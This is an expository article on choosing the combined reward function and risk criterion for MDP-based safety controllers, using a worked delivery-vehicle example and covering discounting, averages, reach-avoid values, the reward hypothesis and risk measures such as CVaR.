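# Choosing the combined reward function for a controller based on a Markov decision process

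## What the designer of an MDP-based controller has to choose

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model for making a series of decisions whose outcomes depend partly on chance. It consists of the states the system may be in, the actions the decision-maker may take, the probabilities of each next state (transition probabilities), and the numbers earned at each step (step rewards). A cost or penalty is a negative step reward. The model has one restriction, called the Markov property, which is that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Earlier events matter only if the present state records them.

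*Non-Traditional Objective Functions for MDPs*, by Koenig, Muise and Sanner, traces the MDP to operations research between about 1950 and 1960. AI researchers later adopted it for planning, and engineers now build safety controllers on it. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes one for aircraft. At each moment, the controller either leaves the aircraft under its normal control software or deploys a recovery system. The controller receives a large negative reward if the aircraft leaves its safety envelope and a smaller one for deploying the recovery system unnecessarily. *Safety controller synthesis* (2020) applies the same model to a manufacturing process in which people and robots share a workspace. Engineers there want to know which design makes incidents least likely, and also which one interferes least with the worker or produces the most while staying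 safe.

An MDP-based controller follows a policy, a rule that determines which action it takes in each state. The designer specifies the MDP and a measure of success, and a program searches for the policy that scores best by that measure. Engineers like this method because nobody has to foresee the right action for every state. But a mistake in the measure leads to behaviour that nobody chose. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) warn that even perfect optimisation is only as good as the measure being optimised.

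### A delivery vehicle with two routes

Suppose a vehicle makes deliveries from a depot by either a short route of 4 steps or a long route of 10. Each step has a penalty of 1, and each delivery earns a reward of 20 on the last step. On the second step of the short route, the vehicle scrapes a machine with probability 0.01. A scrape adds a penalty of C = 1,000, and the vehicle then continues to its destination. The long route has no such risk.

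A run is one complete sequence of states, actions and step rewards. In this example, a run is one trip, and there are three possible runs.

| Run | Probability on that route | Step rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route, no scrape | 0.99 | −1, −1, −1, +19 | 16 |
| Short route, scrape | 0.01 | −1, −1,001, −1, +19 | −984 |
| Long route | 1 | −1 nine times, then +19 | 10 |

The state consists only of the vehicle's position. There are fourteen states: the depot, three points along the short route, nine along the long route, and the destination. The controller has a real choice only at the depot, so there are two deterministic policies to compare, always taking the short route and always taking the long one.

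The expected total for a trip is 0.99 × 16 + 0.01 × (−984) = 6 by the short route and 10 by the long route. A controller that maximises the expected total therefore takes the long route, although 99 in 100 trips by the short route would earn 16.

A policy is optimal if no other policy outscores it, so the term has meaning only after someone has chosen the score. With these numbers, "always long" is optimal when the score is the expected total of one trip.

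### How a program finds the optimal policy

A designer who knows the transition probabilities usually uses dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end. Before the last step of the short route, the vehicle's expected remaining reward is 20 − 1 = 19. One step earlier it is 18. Before the second step it is 7, after subtracting 1 for the step and 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 for the chance of a scrape. At the depot, the short route is therefore worth 6. The same calculation gives 10 for the long route, so the policy takes the long route.

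The general rule behind this arithmetic is the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of Σ p(s′ | s, a) × [ r(s, a, s′) + V(s′) ]

V(s) is the value of state s, the largest expected total reward from there on. The probability that action a leads from s to s′ is p(s′ | s, a), and r(s, a, s′) is the expected reward for that step. The sum runs over all possible next states. *Markov Decision Problems*, a chapter of a draft textbook on control and reinforcement learning, applies the method to a robot in a maze, where every step short of the goal carries a penalty of 1. The time needed to try every sequence of actions grows exponentially with the number of steps. The backward calculation stores and reuses one number for each state at each step, so its time grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

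The designer often has no such model. In the aircraft example, the normal control software is a black box, and the designers assume they have no access to the transition probabilities. They instead use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, records the rewards that follow, and shifts its policy towards the actions that have brought the highest rewards.

Even a complete model may be too large to solve exactly. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, and Sutton and Barto estimated that an exact solution would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of the time (2018, textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*). Learning programs compute approximate solutions instead, and they can use most of their computation on the states that occur often.

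A method like that can miss rare accidents. Suppose a learner has tried the short route 50 times. The chance that it has never had the scrape is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 60 per cent. In that case it would value the short route at 16 and prefer it, and so fail to find the optimal policy. Which policy counts as optimal is a separate matter that depends on what the designer has written down.

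### State representation, reward numbers and combined reward function

The designer has three things to choose. One is the state representation, which is the set of variables that the controller's model keeps about the system and its surroundings. Sutton and Barto give the example of a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. Its state is its battery charge, either high or low, and it uses only this to decide whether to search, wait for someone to bring a can, or go back to recharge. They treat the Markov property as a requirement that the state include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. Choosing a state that meets this requirement is, in their words, "at present more art than science". The delivery vehicle's state leaves out whether the vehicle has already scraped a machine. This does no harm for the expected total, since a scrape changes nothing about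 the later steps.

The designer then chooses the reward numbers. *Objectives*, a set of Stanford lecture notes (Van Roy, 2025), gives two possible rewards for the game of Tetris. A move could earn the number of rows it clears, or it could earn nothing unless it ends the game, which would bring a very large penalty. The board, pieces and moves are the same under both rewards, but the program maximises something different. For the delivery vehicle, the reward numbers are the 1, the 20 and C.

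The last choice is the combined reward function, which turns all the step rewards of a run, over time and across objectives, into one number. For the vehicle, it adds the step rewards, but it could just as well take their average or the worst single step. When a system has several objectives, as the shared workspace does with incidents, nuisance to workers and output, the function must also set how much each one counts relative to the others.

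This function has many names, which makes the literature harder to search. Knox and colleagues note that it is called return in reinforcement learning, utility in utility theory, fitness in evolutionary algorithms, objective in optimisation, and performance metric or score more generally. Control engineers reverse the sign and call it cost.

One number for each run is still not enough to choose a policy. A trip by the short route is worth 16 or −984, and nobody knows beforehand which it will be. Van Roy makes the general point that rewards arrive only after the choice of policy, so the choice has to rest on expectations about the future. The combined reward function therefore needs a risk criterion to complete it: a rule that turns the spread of that number over possible runs into one score for the policy, such as its mean or its worst case. Knox and colleagues write the usual arrangement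 as

J(π) = E[ G(τ) ]

where π is a policy, τ a run that the policy produces, G the combined reward function and J the policy's score. The E stands for the mean. A designer who copies this line has accepted a risk criterion along with it, whatever G may be.

*Markov Decision Problems* distinguishes a Markov decision *process* from a Markov decision *problem*. The process comprises the states, actions, transitions and rewards. The problem adds a definition of an optimal policy, which includes the discount factor, the optimisation criterion and the number of steps that count. On this division, the combined reward function belongs to the problem rather than to the model of the world, so two designers could agree on every state, probability and reward in the delivery example and still pose different problems.

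### Why the expected discounted sum looks settled

Few designers encounter the combined reward function as a decision, partly because of how textbooks present it. Sutton and Barto first define the return as "some specific function of the reward sequence", which leaves the choice of function open, and then give the sum as the simplest case. They soon introduce the discounted sum, which multiplies each reward by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. They use it for most of the book because some tasks never end, and a plain sum of the rewards may then be infinite, whereas the discounted sum stays finite if γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. This reason is mathematical and applies equally to a vehicle, a power station or a game.

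Koenig and colleagues write more bluntly that planners often minimise the expected discounted cost "purely for mathematical convenience". In their account, the early operations researchers studied several objective functions for MDPs. The AI researchers who followed cared more about fast planning, and almost all of their early work minimised the expected total cost. The backward calculation for the delivery vehicle shows why a total is convenient. The total splits into the reward of this step and the total of the remaining steps, so the program has to keep only one number per state.

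Sutton and Barto's reward hypothesis is also a principled defence of the sum. The hypothesis is that all we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. If that is right, a designer loses nothing by fixing the combined reward function as the sum, because the step rewards can express any purpose. Sutton and Barto base the claim mainly on practical examples, such as robots that learn to walk and programs that learn chess, and they accept that the framework may not represent every decision problem usefully.

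Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, arguing that many objectives cannot be written as a discounted sum of rewards. Examples include keeping rewards steady, finding the single best result in a search for new drugs, and limiting the worst outcome in driving. A designer who accepts the reward hypothesis can try to imitate such objectives by rewriting the step rewards, but this often enlarges the model by adding variables to the state, and rewards that reliably produce the desired behaviour are hard to write by hand.

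Software can make the choice of combined reward function even easier to overlook. Gymnasium's *Env* documents a standard interface between a learning program and its environment. At each step, the designer's code returns an observation, one reward number, two flags that mark the end of a run, and a dictionary for extra information. The interface has no field for how to combine the rewards of a run, so the learning algorithm determines this. Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.ppo.ppo* implements a common algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, with more than twenty settings. One is the discount factor, which defaults to 0.99, but none offers a different rule for combining rewards. A designer can therefore train a controller without writing any code that specifies the combined reward function. The *API Documentation* for POMDPs.jl, a planning library, lists the discount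 factor as a function of the MDP, alongside its actions and terminal states, which can make it look like another fact about the system.

Software can instead require the user to choose how rewards combine over time, as PRISM, a program that calculates properties of probabilistic models, does. PRISM's *Reward-based properties* lists the kinds of reward a user can ask about: the total, the amount accumulated up to a time limit, the reward at one instant, the long-run reward, or the amount accumulated before some condition holds. The user has to name one of them in the query, but each of these queries concerns an expected value, so the user does not choose to use the mean.

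The choice of combined reward function matters because reasonable functions can lead to different behaviour. Knox and colleagues say that different measures typically rank policies differently and make different policies optimal. Tang and colleagues illustrate this with three paths through a small environment. The states and rewards stay fixed, but the preferred path depends on whether one takes the sum, the mean or the maximum. They built that environment to make the point, so it shows that the choice of function can change the policy, but not how often it does so in systems that people build.

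For the delivery vehicle, the expected total reward is 10 by the long route and 6 by the short route. Would another combined reward function send the vehicle by the short route if the fourteen states, the probability of a scrape and all the reward numbers stayed the same?

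## Combining rewards over time

With C = 1,000, the vehicle takes the short route if its controller follows either of two standard rules, maximising the discounted sum of rewards over a trip or maximising the long-run average reward per step. It takes the long route if the controller maximises the total reward or the lowest reward in any single step.

*Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints* (Wen, Ehlers and Topcu, 2015) also separates the combined reward function from the step rewards and the risk criterion. It gives the discounted sum and the long-run average as examples of a combined reward function, and the mean and the minimum over possible runs as examples of a risk criterion. The calculations for the vehicle always use the mean as the risk criterion, so any difference in behaviour comes only from the combined reward function.

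### The standard rules and their equations

Let r₁, r₂, …, r_T be the step rewards of a run with T steps. The total is

G = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

The total reward is the sum of all rewards, each counted the same whenever it arrives. It suits tasks that end, such as one delivery. Its Bellman equation gave the values 6 and 10 for the two routes.

A finite-horizon total stops adding after a fixed number of steps, whether or not the vehicle has arrived. Its equation has to keep track of n, the number of steps left:

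V(s, n) = max over a of Σ p(s′ | s, a) × [ r(s, a, s′) + V(s′, n − 1) ], with V(s, 0) = 0

The best action in a state can therefore change as time runs out. The length of the horizon matters too. With a horizon of 4 to 9 steps, the short route scores 6 and the long route scores between −4 and −9, because the long route earns its delivery reward only on the tenth step.

The discounted sum and its Bellman equation are

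G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

V(s) = max over a of Σ p(s′ | s, a) × [ r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

With γ = 0.9, a reward on the tenth step counts for 0.9⁹, or 39 per cent, of its undiscounted value. γ can be interpreted as the probability that the task continues after each step. The vehicle's trip would then have a one-in-ten chance of ending at every step, but nothing in the example suggests this.

The long-run average suits tasks that repeat without end:

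G = the limit of (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) / T as T grows

Early and late rewards count equally, and anything that happens only a limited number of times has no effect. The Bellman equation needs two quantities, the gain g and the bias h:

g + h(s) = max over a of Σ p(s′ | s, a) × [ r(s, a, s′) + h(s′) ]

The gain is the best average reward per step. The bias of a state is the extra total reward from starting there rather than in another state. If the vehicle keeps taking the short route, its gain is 1.5. The point just before the destination then has a bias of 17.5 compared with the depot, because the vehicle is about to earn 19 instead of the average 1.5. This form of the equation assumes that the same average is attainable from every state. Otherwise, g also depends on the state.

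The minimum rule scores a run by its worst step:

G = min(r₁, r₂, …, r_T)

V(s) = max over a of min( r(s, a), V(s′) )

This equation holds when the outcome of each action is certain. The maximum rule scores a run by its best step, and its equation has "max" in place of the inner "min". Neither rule adds up the rewards, so one bad step counts the same as a hundred equally bad ones.

### Four rules applied to the delivery vehicle

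For the average, suppose that the vehicle starts a new trip from the depot as soon as it finishes the last one.

| Combined reward function | Short route | Long route | Choice at C = 1,000 | Penalty at which the choice switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total of one trip | 6 | 10 | Long | 600 |
| Discounted sum of one trip, γ = 0.9 | 2.14 | 1.24 | Short | about 1,101 |
| Average per step over repeated trips | 1.5 | 1 | Short | 1,200 |
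| Minimum step reward of one trip (expected value) | −11 | −1 | Long | any C above 0 |

Below the penalty in the last column the vehicle takes the short route, and above it the long one.

If nothing goes wrong, the short route has a total reward of 16 and the long route 10, a difference of 6. The expected penalty for a scrape is 0.01 × C, which equals this difference when C is 600.

Discounting favours the short route because its delivery comes six steps earlier. The reward of 19 on the last step is discounted to 13.85 on the short route and 7.36 on the long one. Without a scrape, the short route's discounted sum is 11.14 and the long route's is 1.24, a difference of about 9.91. A scrape would happen on the second step, so the risk of one lowers the short route's expected sum by 0.9 × 0.01 × C. The two routes are therefore equal when C is about 1,101.

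The average takes into account what the vehicle could do with the time it saves. At C = 1,000 the long route earns 4 more per trip but takes six more steps, and at the short route's 1.5 per step the vehicle could have earned 9 in that time. The two routes break even at C = 1,200, where the short route's total falls to 4, an average of 1 per step. This assumes that a scrape takes no time. If the vehicle needed repairs, the break-even penalty would be lower.

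Under the minimum rule, the delivery reward never counts, since it is never the worst step. It therefore can't offset the risk of a scrape, and any penalty above 0 rules out the short route. A safe route also scores −1 whether it takes 10 steps or 1,000. Under the maximum rule, the penalty never affects the score, so both routes score 19 at every value of C. If the designer discounts the maximum to break the tie, the short route always scores higher.

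The choice of rule matters only at some penalties. At C = 500, all the rules in the table except the minimum give the short route, and at C = 2,000 all four give the long one. The rules differ most when the expected harm from taking the risk is close to what taking it saves.

The discount factor needs to be chosen as carefully as the rule. At C = 1,000, the discounted sum of one trip is higher for the short route only if γ lies between about 0.72 and 0.93. Above that range, delivering six steps later reduces the delivery's discounted value only a little. Below it, even the short route's delivery is discounted too heavily to outweigh a possible scrape on the second step. A designer who lowers γ from 1 would see the vehicle switch to the short, risky route and then back to the long one. At 0.99, the default in Stable-Baselines3, it takes the long route.

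The switching penalty also depends on whether the model ends at the destination or starts again at the depot. With γ = 0.9, repeating the trips raises it from about 1,101 to about 1,165. As γ approaches 1, the penalty approaches 600 if the model ends after one trip and 1,200 if the trips repeat.

### Bellman equations for other rules

The backward calculation does not depend on addition. Tang and colleagues show that it works for any rule that a program can compute by taking in one reward at a time while storing a fixed number of values. The designer supplies a starting value, an update that takes in one more reward, and a final operation that turns the stored values into a score. For a fixed policy, with τ(s) for the stored values at state s and ▷ for the update, the generalised Bellman equation is

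τ(s) = r(s) ▷ τ(s′)

The discounted sum starts at 0 and is updated to r + γτ, while the minimum starts at infinity and is updated to min(r, τ). The mean needs two stored values, a count and a sum. Working backwards along the long route, we get (1, 19), then (2, 18), and so on until (10, 10), and the final operation divides the sum by the count to give 1. The variance also needs the sum of squares. The framework doesn't cover the median because no fixed number of stored values is enough to compute it exactly.

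Tang and colleagues require the update to be contractive, which ensures that repeated updates have only one possible answer. An update is contractive if taking in the same reward shrinks the gap between any two estimates of the future to at most a fixed fraction, less than 1, of its previous size. The discounted sum meets this condition because it multiplies the gap by γ, but the plain total does not, because adding the same reward to both estimates leaves the gap unchanged. A task that always ends can still use the plain total, because the calculation can start from the last step.

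The rule for combining rewards must also allow an optimal policy, which in this framework is one at least as good as every other policy from every state. Some rules allow no such policy. Suppose a vehicle halfway through a trip can finish with one step worth 5 or two steps worth 4 each. The single step has the higher mean, 5 against 4. But if the trip began with a step worth −5, the mean of the whole trip is 0 with the single step and 1 with the two steps. The best choice at the halfway point depends on earlier rewards, so a calculation that works backwards from the end can choose wrongly.

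Chance creates a further difficulty for the minimum and maximum. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so a program that adds rewards can replace each uncertain future with its expected value, but this replacement fails for a minimum. Suppose the short route passed two machines, with a 0.01 chance of a scrape at each. The lowest expected reward for any step would be −11, but the expected value of the lowest step reward would be −20.9, because there are two chances of a very bad step. According to Tang and colleagues, an early method for the maximum, published in 2006, made this kind of mistake. Their equations avoid it by passing back the whole probability distribution of the stored values, but Tang and colleagues leave open when the learning converges in that setting.

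Their experiments change the rule while keeping the rewards fixed. In a grid of 3 by 4 squares with small penalties for movement and a reward at the goal, the controller using the discounted maximum ignored the penalties on the way and favoured short paths. With the discounted minimum it avoided the squares with the largest penalties, and with the mean it favoured a high reward per step. In a lunar lander simulation, the discounted sum produced smooth landings. With the discounted maximum the lander fired its engines aggressively and risked crashing, while with the minimum it descended cautiously. A designer might well add a variance term to make a controller steadier, but when the researchers subtracted the variance of the rewards from the discounted sum, the lander stayed in the air until the run ended. Landing and crashing both bring large rewards or penalties, which increase the variance.

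In the experiment closest to practical use, the score was the Sharpe ratio (the mean return divided by its standard deviation) of a portfolio spread over 11 sectors of the American stock market. Optimising the ratio directly gave 1.12 on the test period. Rewarding each step with the change in the ratio gave 0.48, and rewarding an approximation of the ratio gave 0.29. With only five training runs for each method and standard deviations of about 0.8 to 1.2, the difference is suggestive at best.

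### Reaching a goal while avoiding a hazard

A controller that maximizes only its worst step reward gains nothing by reaching a goal. If the vehicle could wait at the depot with a reward of 0 per step, it would never leave, because the worst step reward on either route is −1. Researchers in safe control address this by combining a maximum over time for the goal with a minimum over time for the hazard.

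Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, build on three such value functions. Let r(s) be positive only at the goal, and let q(s) be positive everywhere except in the hazard. Then

reach = max over t of r(s_t)

avoid = min over t of q(s_t)

reach-avoid = max over t of min{ r(s_t), the lowest q up to time t }

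A positive reach-avoid value means that the controller gets to the goal without touching the hazard on the way. The Bellman equation, from work by Hsu and colleagues in 2021, is

V(s) = min{ max{ max over a of V(f(s, a)), r(s) }, q(s) }

where f(s, a) is the state that follows. The inner part takes the better of the present reward and the best value available from the next state. The outer minimum then limits the result to q(s), so a single hazardous state is enough to make the value of the whole path negative. A version with a discount factor makes the update contractive, and its answer approaches the undiscounted one as γ approaches 1.

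Suppose a scrape were a separate state for the delivery vehicle, and r and q were always either 1 or −1. Every trip by the long route would score 1. A trip by the short route would score 1 without a scrape and −1 with one, for a mean of 0.98. The vehicle would take the long route, and the designer would never have to choose C. But the designer could no longer specify that 100 quick deliveries outweigh a scrape.

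The reach-avoid value does not depend on what happens after arrival. An aircraft could enter the right airspace on a course that makes a later crash unavoidable and still get a positive value. Sharpless and colleagues therefore define a reach-always-avoid value, the smaller of the best reward and the worst q over the whole run. They prove that a program can compute this value in two stages. The program first finds the best avoid value from every state, then solves an ordinary reach-avoid problem in which the reward at each state is capped at that state's avoid value. Arriving at the goal then counts only if the controller can stay safe afterwards. They give a similar result for visiting two goals in either order. In both problems the best action can depend on what has already happened, so the state must include the best and worst values so far.

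A learning algorithm based on these values came first or second in every task when tested against ten other methods in four simulated environments, including an F-16 aircraft and a two-legged running robot. Most of the other methods often met one of the two objectives, but few met both in the harder environments.

The proofs assume that each action has only one possible outcome. When outcomes are random, the algorithm takes expectations in the wrong order, as in the example of the two machines, and Sharpless and colleagues say that guarantees for this case need more work. They also tested the running robot with random noise. In the task of reaching a goal and staying safe, their method beat the next best by 8 to 22 per cent at noise levels up to moderate, but all the methods did equally badly at the highest level. The lack of a guarantee is a serious problem for a controller that must handle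 rare, random accidents.

### The long-run average as a probability of staying safe

The designer can also use the long-run average to express avoidance by changing what earns a reward. *Probabilistic Safety Guarantee for Stochastic Control Systems Using Average Reward MDPs* (Omidi, Petrik and colleagues, 2025) gives a reward of 1 for every step inside a safe region and 0 for every step outside it. It also changes the transition probabilities so that a system that leaves the region can never return.

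A run that never leaves then has an average of 1, while a run that leaves has an average of 0 because it earns finitely many 1s and then only 0s. The expected average therefore equals the probability of never leaving. Omidi and colleagues prove that a controller can keep the system safe for ever from state s with probability at least α if and only if α is no greater than g*(s), the best expected average attainable from s.

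A standard linear program computes these averages. It minimises a weighted sum of the values g(s), subject to two conditions on g and h for every state and action:

g(s) ≥ Σ p(s′ | s, a) × g(s′)

g(s) + h(s) ≥ [1 if s is safe, otherwise 0] + Σ p(s′ | s, a) × h(s′)

A companion program gives the actions. No discount factor appears in either.

Omidi and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems with random disturbances: a double integrator, which is a point on a line whose acceleration the controller sets, and an inverted pendulum. They compared it with a minimum-discounted-reward method, which evaluates a run by its worst moment and adds a discount to make the calculation converge. Changing the discount rate changed which states that method counted as safe. The safe set from the average method matched the one that the minimum-discounted-reward method gives with no discounting,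 which the researchers treat as the correct answer.

The average method also gives degrees of safety. As the required probability fell from 1 towards 0.4, the pendulum's safe set almost doubled in size, while the double integrator's grew only slightly. The average method's computing time also rose much more slowly with the number of states than the discounted method's. However, the two methods used different types of solver, a linear program and value iteration, so this does not show that averaging itself is faster than discounting. Both systems have only two state variables, and a grid over many more would soon become too large for either method.

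The guarantee depends on the transition probabilities, which Omidi and colleagues estimated from 100 simulations of each action in each state. An event with a probability of 0.001 would be missing from 100 simulations about 90 per cent of the time. Omidi and colleagues cut off their disturbances at fixed limits, which the disturbances often reached, so missing rare events matters less in their two tests than it would in a system with rare faults.

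The new rewards favor the long route for the delivery vehicle, whereas the short route had the higher average under the original rewards. If a scrape counts as leaving the safe region, the long route scores 1 and the short route scores 0, because a vehicle that repeats a 0.01 risk forever will eventually scrape the machine. But a route with a one-in-a-million risk per trip would also score 0. The rule cannot rank policies that all fail eventually, even if one lasts ten thousand times longer than another. To compare such policies, a designer needs a finite horizon or a different score.

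### What a sum of rewards can express

If Sutton and Barto's reward hypothesis is right, a designer never needs these other rules. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) establishes exactly when the hypothesis holds. The paper represents a goal as a preference between probability distributions over possible histories and proves that an expected sum of rewards can express this preference if and only if the preference satisfies five axioms.

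Four of the axioms come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

- Completeness: for any two distributions, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: preferences do not go round in circles.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, this remains true after mixing each with the same share of some third option.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

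Together, these conditions ensure that there is a utility u that assigns a number to each history and whose expected value matches the preferences. They already allow rewards to be summed, since the reward for each step can be the change in u that the step brings. But that reward may depend on the entire history, while an ordinary MDP reward depends only on the latest step.

The fifth axiom closes this gap. Bowling and colleagues call it temporal γ-indifference. In terms of utility, it requires that for every possible step t there is a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for any two futures A and B,

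u(t then A) − u(t then B) = γ(t) × [ u(A) − u(B) ]

Putting a step in front of two futures may weaken the preference between them, but always by the same factor. If all five axioms hold, there is a reward r(t) for which

u(t then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

for every history h. The discount may differ from step to step, so this one formula covers the total, the discounted sum and the long-run average. Here the discount factor is part of the preference itself. A designer who sets γ to 0.9 to help an algorithm converge has therefore changed the goal.

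The minimum rule fails the fifth axiom because it would require two values of γ(t) for the same step. Suppose a step with reward −1 is added before each of two futures. If the worst steps in those futures are worth −1,001 and −1, the added step leaves the gap between them unchanged, so γ(t) would have to be 1. If the worst step in one future is worth −1 and the other future is a single step worth 19, the added step removes the gap, so γ(t) would have to be 0. A sum of step rewards can replace the expected minimum only if the reward depends on the worst step so far, which the state would have to record.

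Limits on an expected quantity fail in a more basic way. Suppose the designer drops the penalty for a scrape and asks for the highest expected total with at most 0.005 expected scrapes per trip. The long route meets the limit and the short route breaks it, so the designer prefers the long route. Now suppose each route is mixed equally with the long route. Mixing the long route with itself changes nothing, so its total is still 10. Mixing the short route with the long route gives a coin toss between them, with exactly 0.005 expected scrapes and a total of 13, so the designer now prefers the coin toss. This reversal violates independence, so the designer's preferences no longer have a utility that a sum of rewards could match, and a richer state cannot fix that. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and cite a 2020 result by Szepesvári that such constrained problems generally cannot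 be turned into ordinary MDPs.

Some goals about risk also require more than a sum of rewards. In another example from Bowling and colleagues, a controller first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses to receive 0 or 1. If the designer penalises variance heavily enough, the best policy always chooses the opposite of the first reward, so that the total is always 1. A policy that depends only on the present state cannot do this unless the state includes the first reward. An expected sum of ordinary rewards always has an optimal policy of that kind, so without the first reward in the state, no such sum can produce the behaviour.

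Abel and colleagues found a different kind of case in 2021, in which a controller passes two junctions and should turn left at one and right at the other, in either order. No reward can make only these two policies optimal, because if both are optimal, then either turn is optimal at each junction, and turning left twice is optimal too. Bowling and colleagues attribute this failure to the fifth axiom, and Abel and colleagues later showed that adding information to the state solves the problem.

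The remaining disagreement is about whether a good goal should obey the axioms. Miura proved in 2022 that rewards with several components can express goals that a single number cannot. Bowling and colleagues reply that these extra goals all violate at least one axiom. A defender of the sum can call the limit on scrapes irrational, since it rules out the short route but allows a coin toss that leads to the short route half the time. But an upper limit on the expected number of accidents is an ordinary engineering requirement, and a designer who has to meet one cannot dismiss it as incoherent. The theorem does not establish whether a given system's purpose satisfies the axioms.

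### The case for and against keeping the sum

Summing rewards has strong practical advantages. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so a program can handle chance with one number per state. Discounting makes the update contractive, which ensures a single answer for any fixed policy. Most existing software also assumes a sum. Tang and colleagues were able to reuse three common learning algorithms with new update rules, but one of the usual shortcuts for estimating an action's value does not work with every rule, so the program may have to do the longer calculation. Proofs about learning under random outcomes are also still incomplete for the minimum and maximum, the alternatives that safety work needs most.

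A designer can often keep the existing solvers and change the rewards. Omidi and colleagues did this by expressing the probability of permanent safety as an average. Their method works because they can prove that the average equals that probability, whereas rewriting rewards by trial and error offers no such proof.

The objection to summing rewards is that good outcomes can compensate for bad ones. Under a total, 63 uneventful trips by the short route earn 1,008, which more than offsets one scrape. This is reasonable if the scrape means a repair bill and the deliveries bring in money to pay it. If the scrape is against a person instead of a machine, most designers would reject the exchange, and raising C only changes the number of deliveries needed to offset the scrape. Under the minimum and reach-avoid rules, no number of deliveries can make up for a scrape within the same run. But these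 rules still take the mean over runs, so other considerations can outweigh a small enough probability of a scrape.

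## Combining the possible outcomes: average, worst case and tail risk

The same policy can produce both good and bad runs, and so far we have scored each policy by the mean over its runs. Other risk criteria give more weight to the bad runs, which can reverse the choice of route.

When the penalty for a scrape is C = 1,000, the long route already has the higher mean total, so the calculations below use C = 500. A trip by the short route then earns 16 with probability 0.99 and −484 with probability 0.01. The long route always earns 10.

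### Formulas for the main risk criteria

Let G be the combined reward of a run. The expected value weights each run by its probability:

E[G] = Σ p(run) × G(run)

The worst case is the lowest value of G among all the runs that the policy can produce:

min over runs of G(run)

The worst case does not depend on the probabilities of the outcomes, as long as they are above 0. It also differs from the minimum rule, which uses the worst step within a single run.

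Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean of the worst share α of runs. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, define it through the value at risk (VaR), which is the smallest total z for which the probability of earning z or less is at least α:

VaR_α = min{ z : P(G ≤ z) ≥ α }

CVaR_α = (1/α) × ∫ VaR_β dβ, with β running from 0 to α

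At α = 1, CVaR equals the mean, and as α approaches 0 it approaches the worst case. For the short route, the worst 5 per cent of trips consist of the 1 per cent with a scrape and another 4 per cent without one:

CVaR = [ 0.01 × (−484) + 0.04 × 16 ] / 0.05 = −84

VaR is a poor criterion on its own because it does not reflect how large the losses beyond its threshold are. At 5 per cent, the short route's VaR is 16 and would stay 16 even if the penalty for a scrape were a million, because fewer than 5 per cent of trips end in one.

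Exponential utility makes large losses count out of proportion to their size:

−(1/β) × ln E[ exp(−βG) ], with β above 0

For small β, as García and Fernández (2015) show in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, this is close to the mean minus β/2 times the variance. A designer can also subtract a measure of spread directly:

E[G] − λ × D(G)

Here D may be the variance, E[(G − E[G])²], or the mean absolute deviation, E|G − E[G]|.

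| Risk criterion | Short route | Long route | Choice at C = 500 | Penalty at which the choice switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 11 | 10 | Short | 600 |
| Exponential utility, β = 0.001 | 9.5 | 10 | Long | about 471 |
| Mean minus 0.001 × variance | 8.5 | 10 | Long | about 423 |
| Mean minus 0.5 × mean absolute deviation | 6.05 | 10 | Long | about 302 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | −84 | 10 | Long | 30 |
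| Worst case | −484 | 10 | Long | 6 |

The choice of route depends on the parameter as well as the formula. Exponential utility gives the short route if β is below about 0.0007, and CVaR gives it if α is above 83 per cent.

The worst case has no parameter to adjust, and it can give absurd results. If the long route had a one-in-a-billion chance of the same scrape, its worst case would be −490, and the vehicle would switch to the short route, where a scrape is ten million times as likely. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) gives the example of a car that never leaves its garage because it must never crash.

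Majumdar and Pavone propose six axioms for a robot's risk criterion, stated for costs in money. A controller that costs no more than another in every outcome must not count as riskier. Adding a fixed cost must add that amount to the risk, and doubling all costs must double the risk. The risk of two tasks together must not exceed the sum of their separate risks, and must equal that sum if their costs always rise and fall together. The risk must depend only on the probabilities of the costs, not on which events cause them. The mean, the worst case and CVaR satisfy all six axioms. Every other criterion that satisfies them is a weighted average of CVaRs at different values of α. Exponential utility fails three of the axioms, and the mean combined with the variance fails five. They doubt that the two axioms about separate tasks make sense for low-level control, such as keeping a robot's torso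 upright, where the tasks can't be performed separately.

### An argument from driving against the mean

Rezaee, Yadmellat and Chamorro (2021), in *Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in the Presence of Uncertainty*, argue that the mean is rarely the right target in practical problems. In their example, an agent walks across a grid beside a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, and a fall gives −20 and ends the run. With probability p, the agent slips towards the cliff instead of making its chosen move. One path runs along the edge, and a longer one stays far enough away for the agent to recover from a slip. At p = 0.1 the longer path has the higher mean reward. At p = 0.01 the path along the edge does, because falls are too rare to outweigh the extra steps.

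Rezaee and colleagues propose valuing each state by its worst possible outcome, and claim that the longer path is then optimal for any value of p. A designer could instead raise the penalty for a fall until the agent kept away from the edge, but Rezaee et al. argue that this tuning is impractical because a real system needs many such penalties and nobody knows the probabilities in advance.

This claim doesn't hold if we apply the rule strictly. Several slips in a row could also carry the agent over the cliff from the longer path, so a fall is possible on both paths. García and Fernández describe a 2003 experiment by Gaskett in a cliff world with random moves, where a learner that used the strict worst case never reached the goal.

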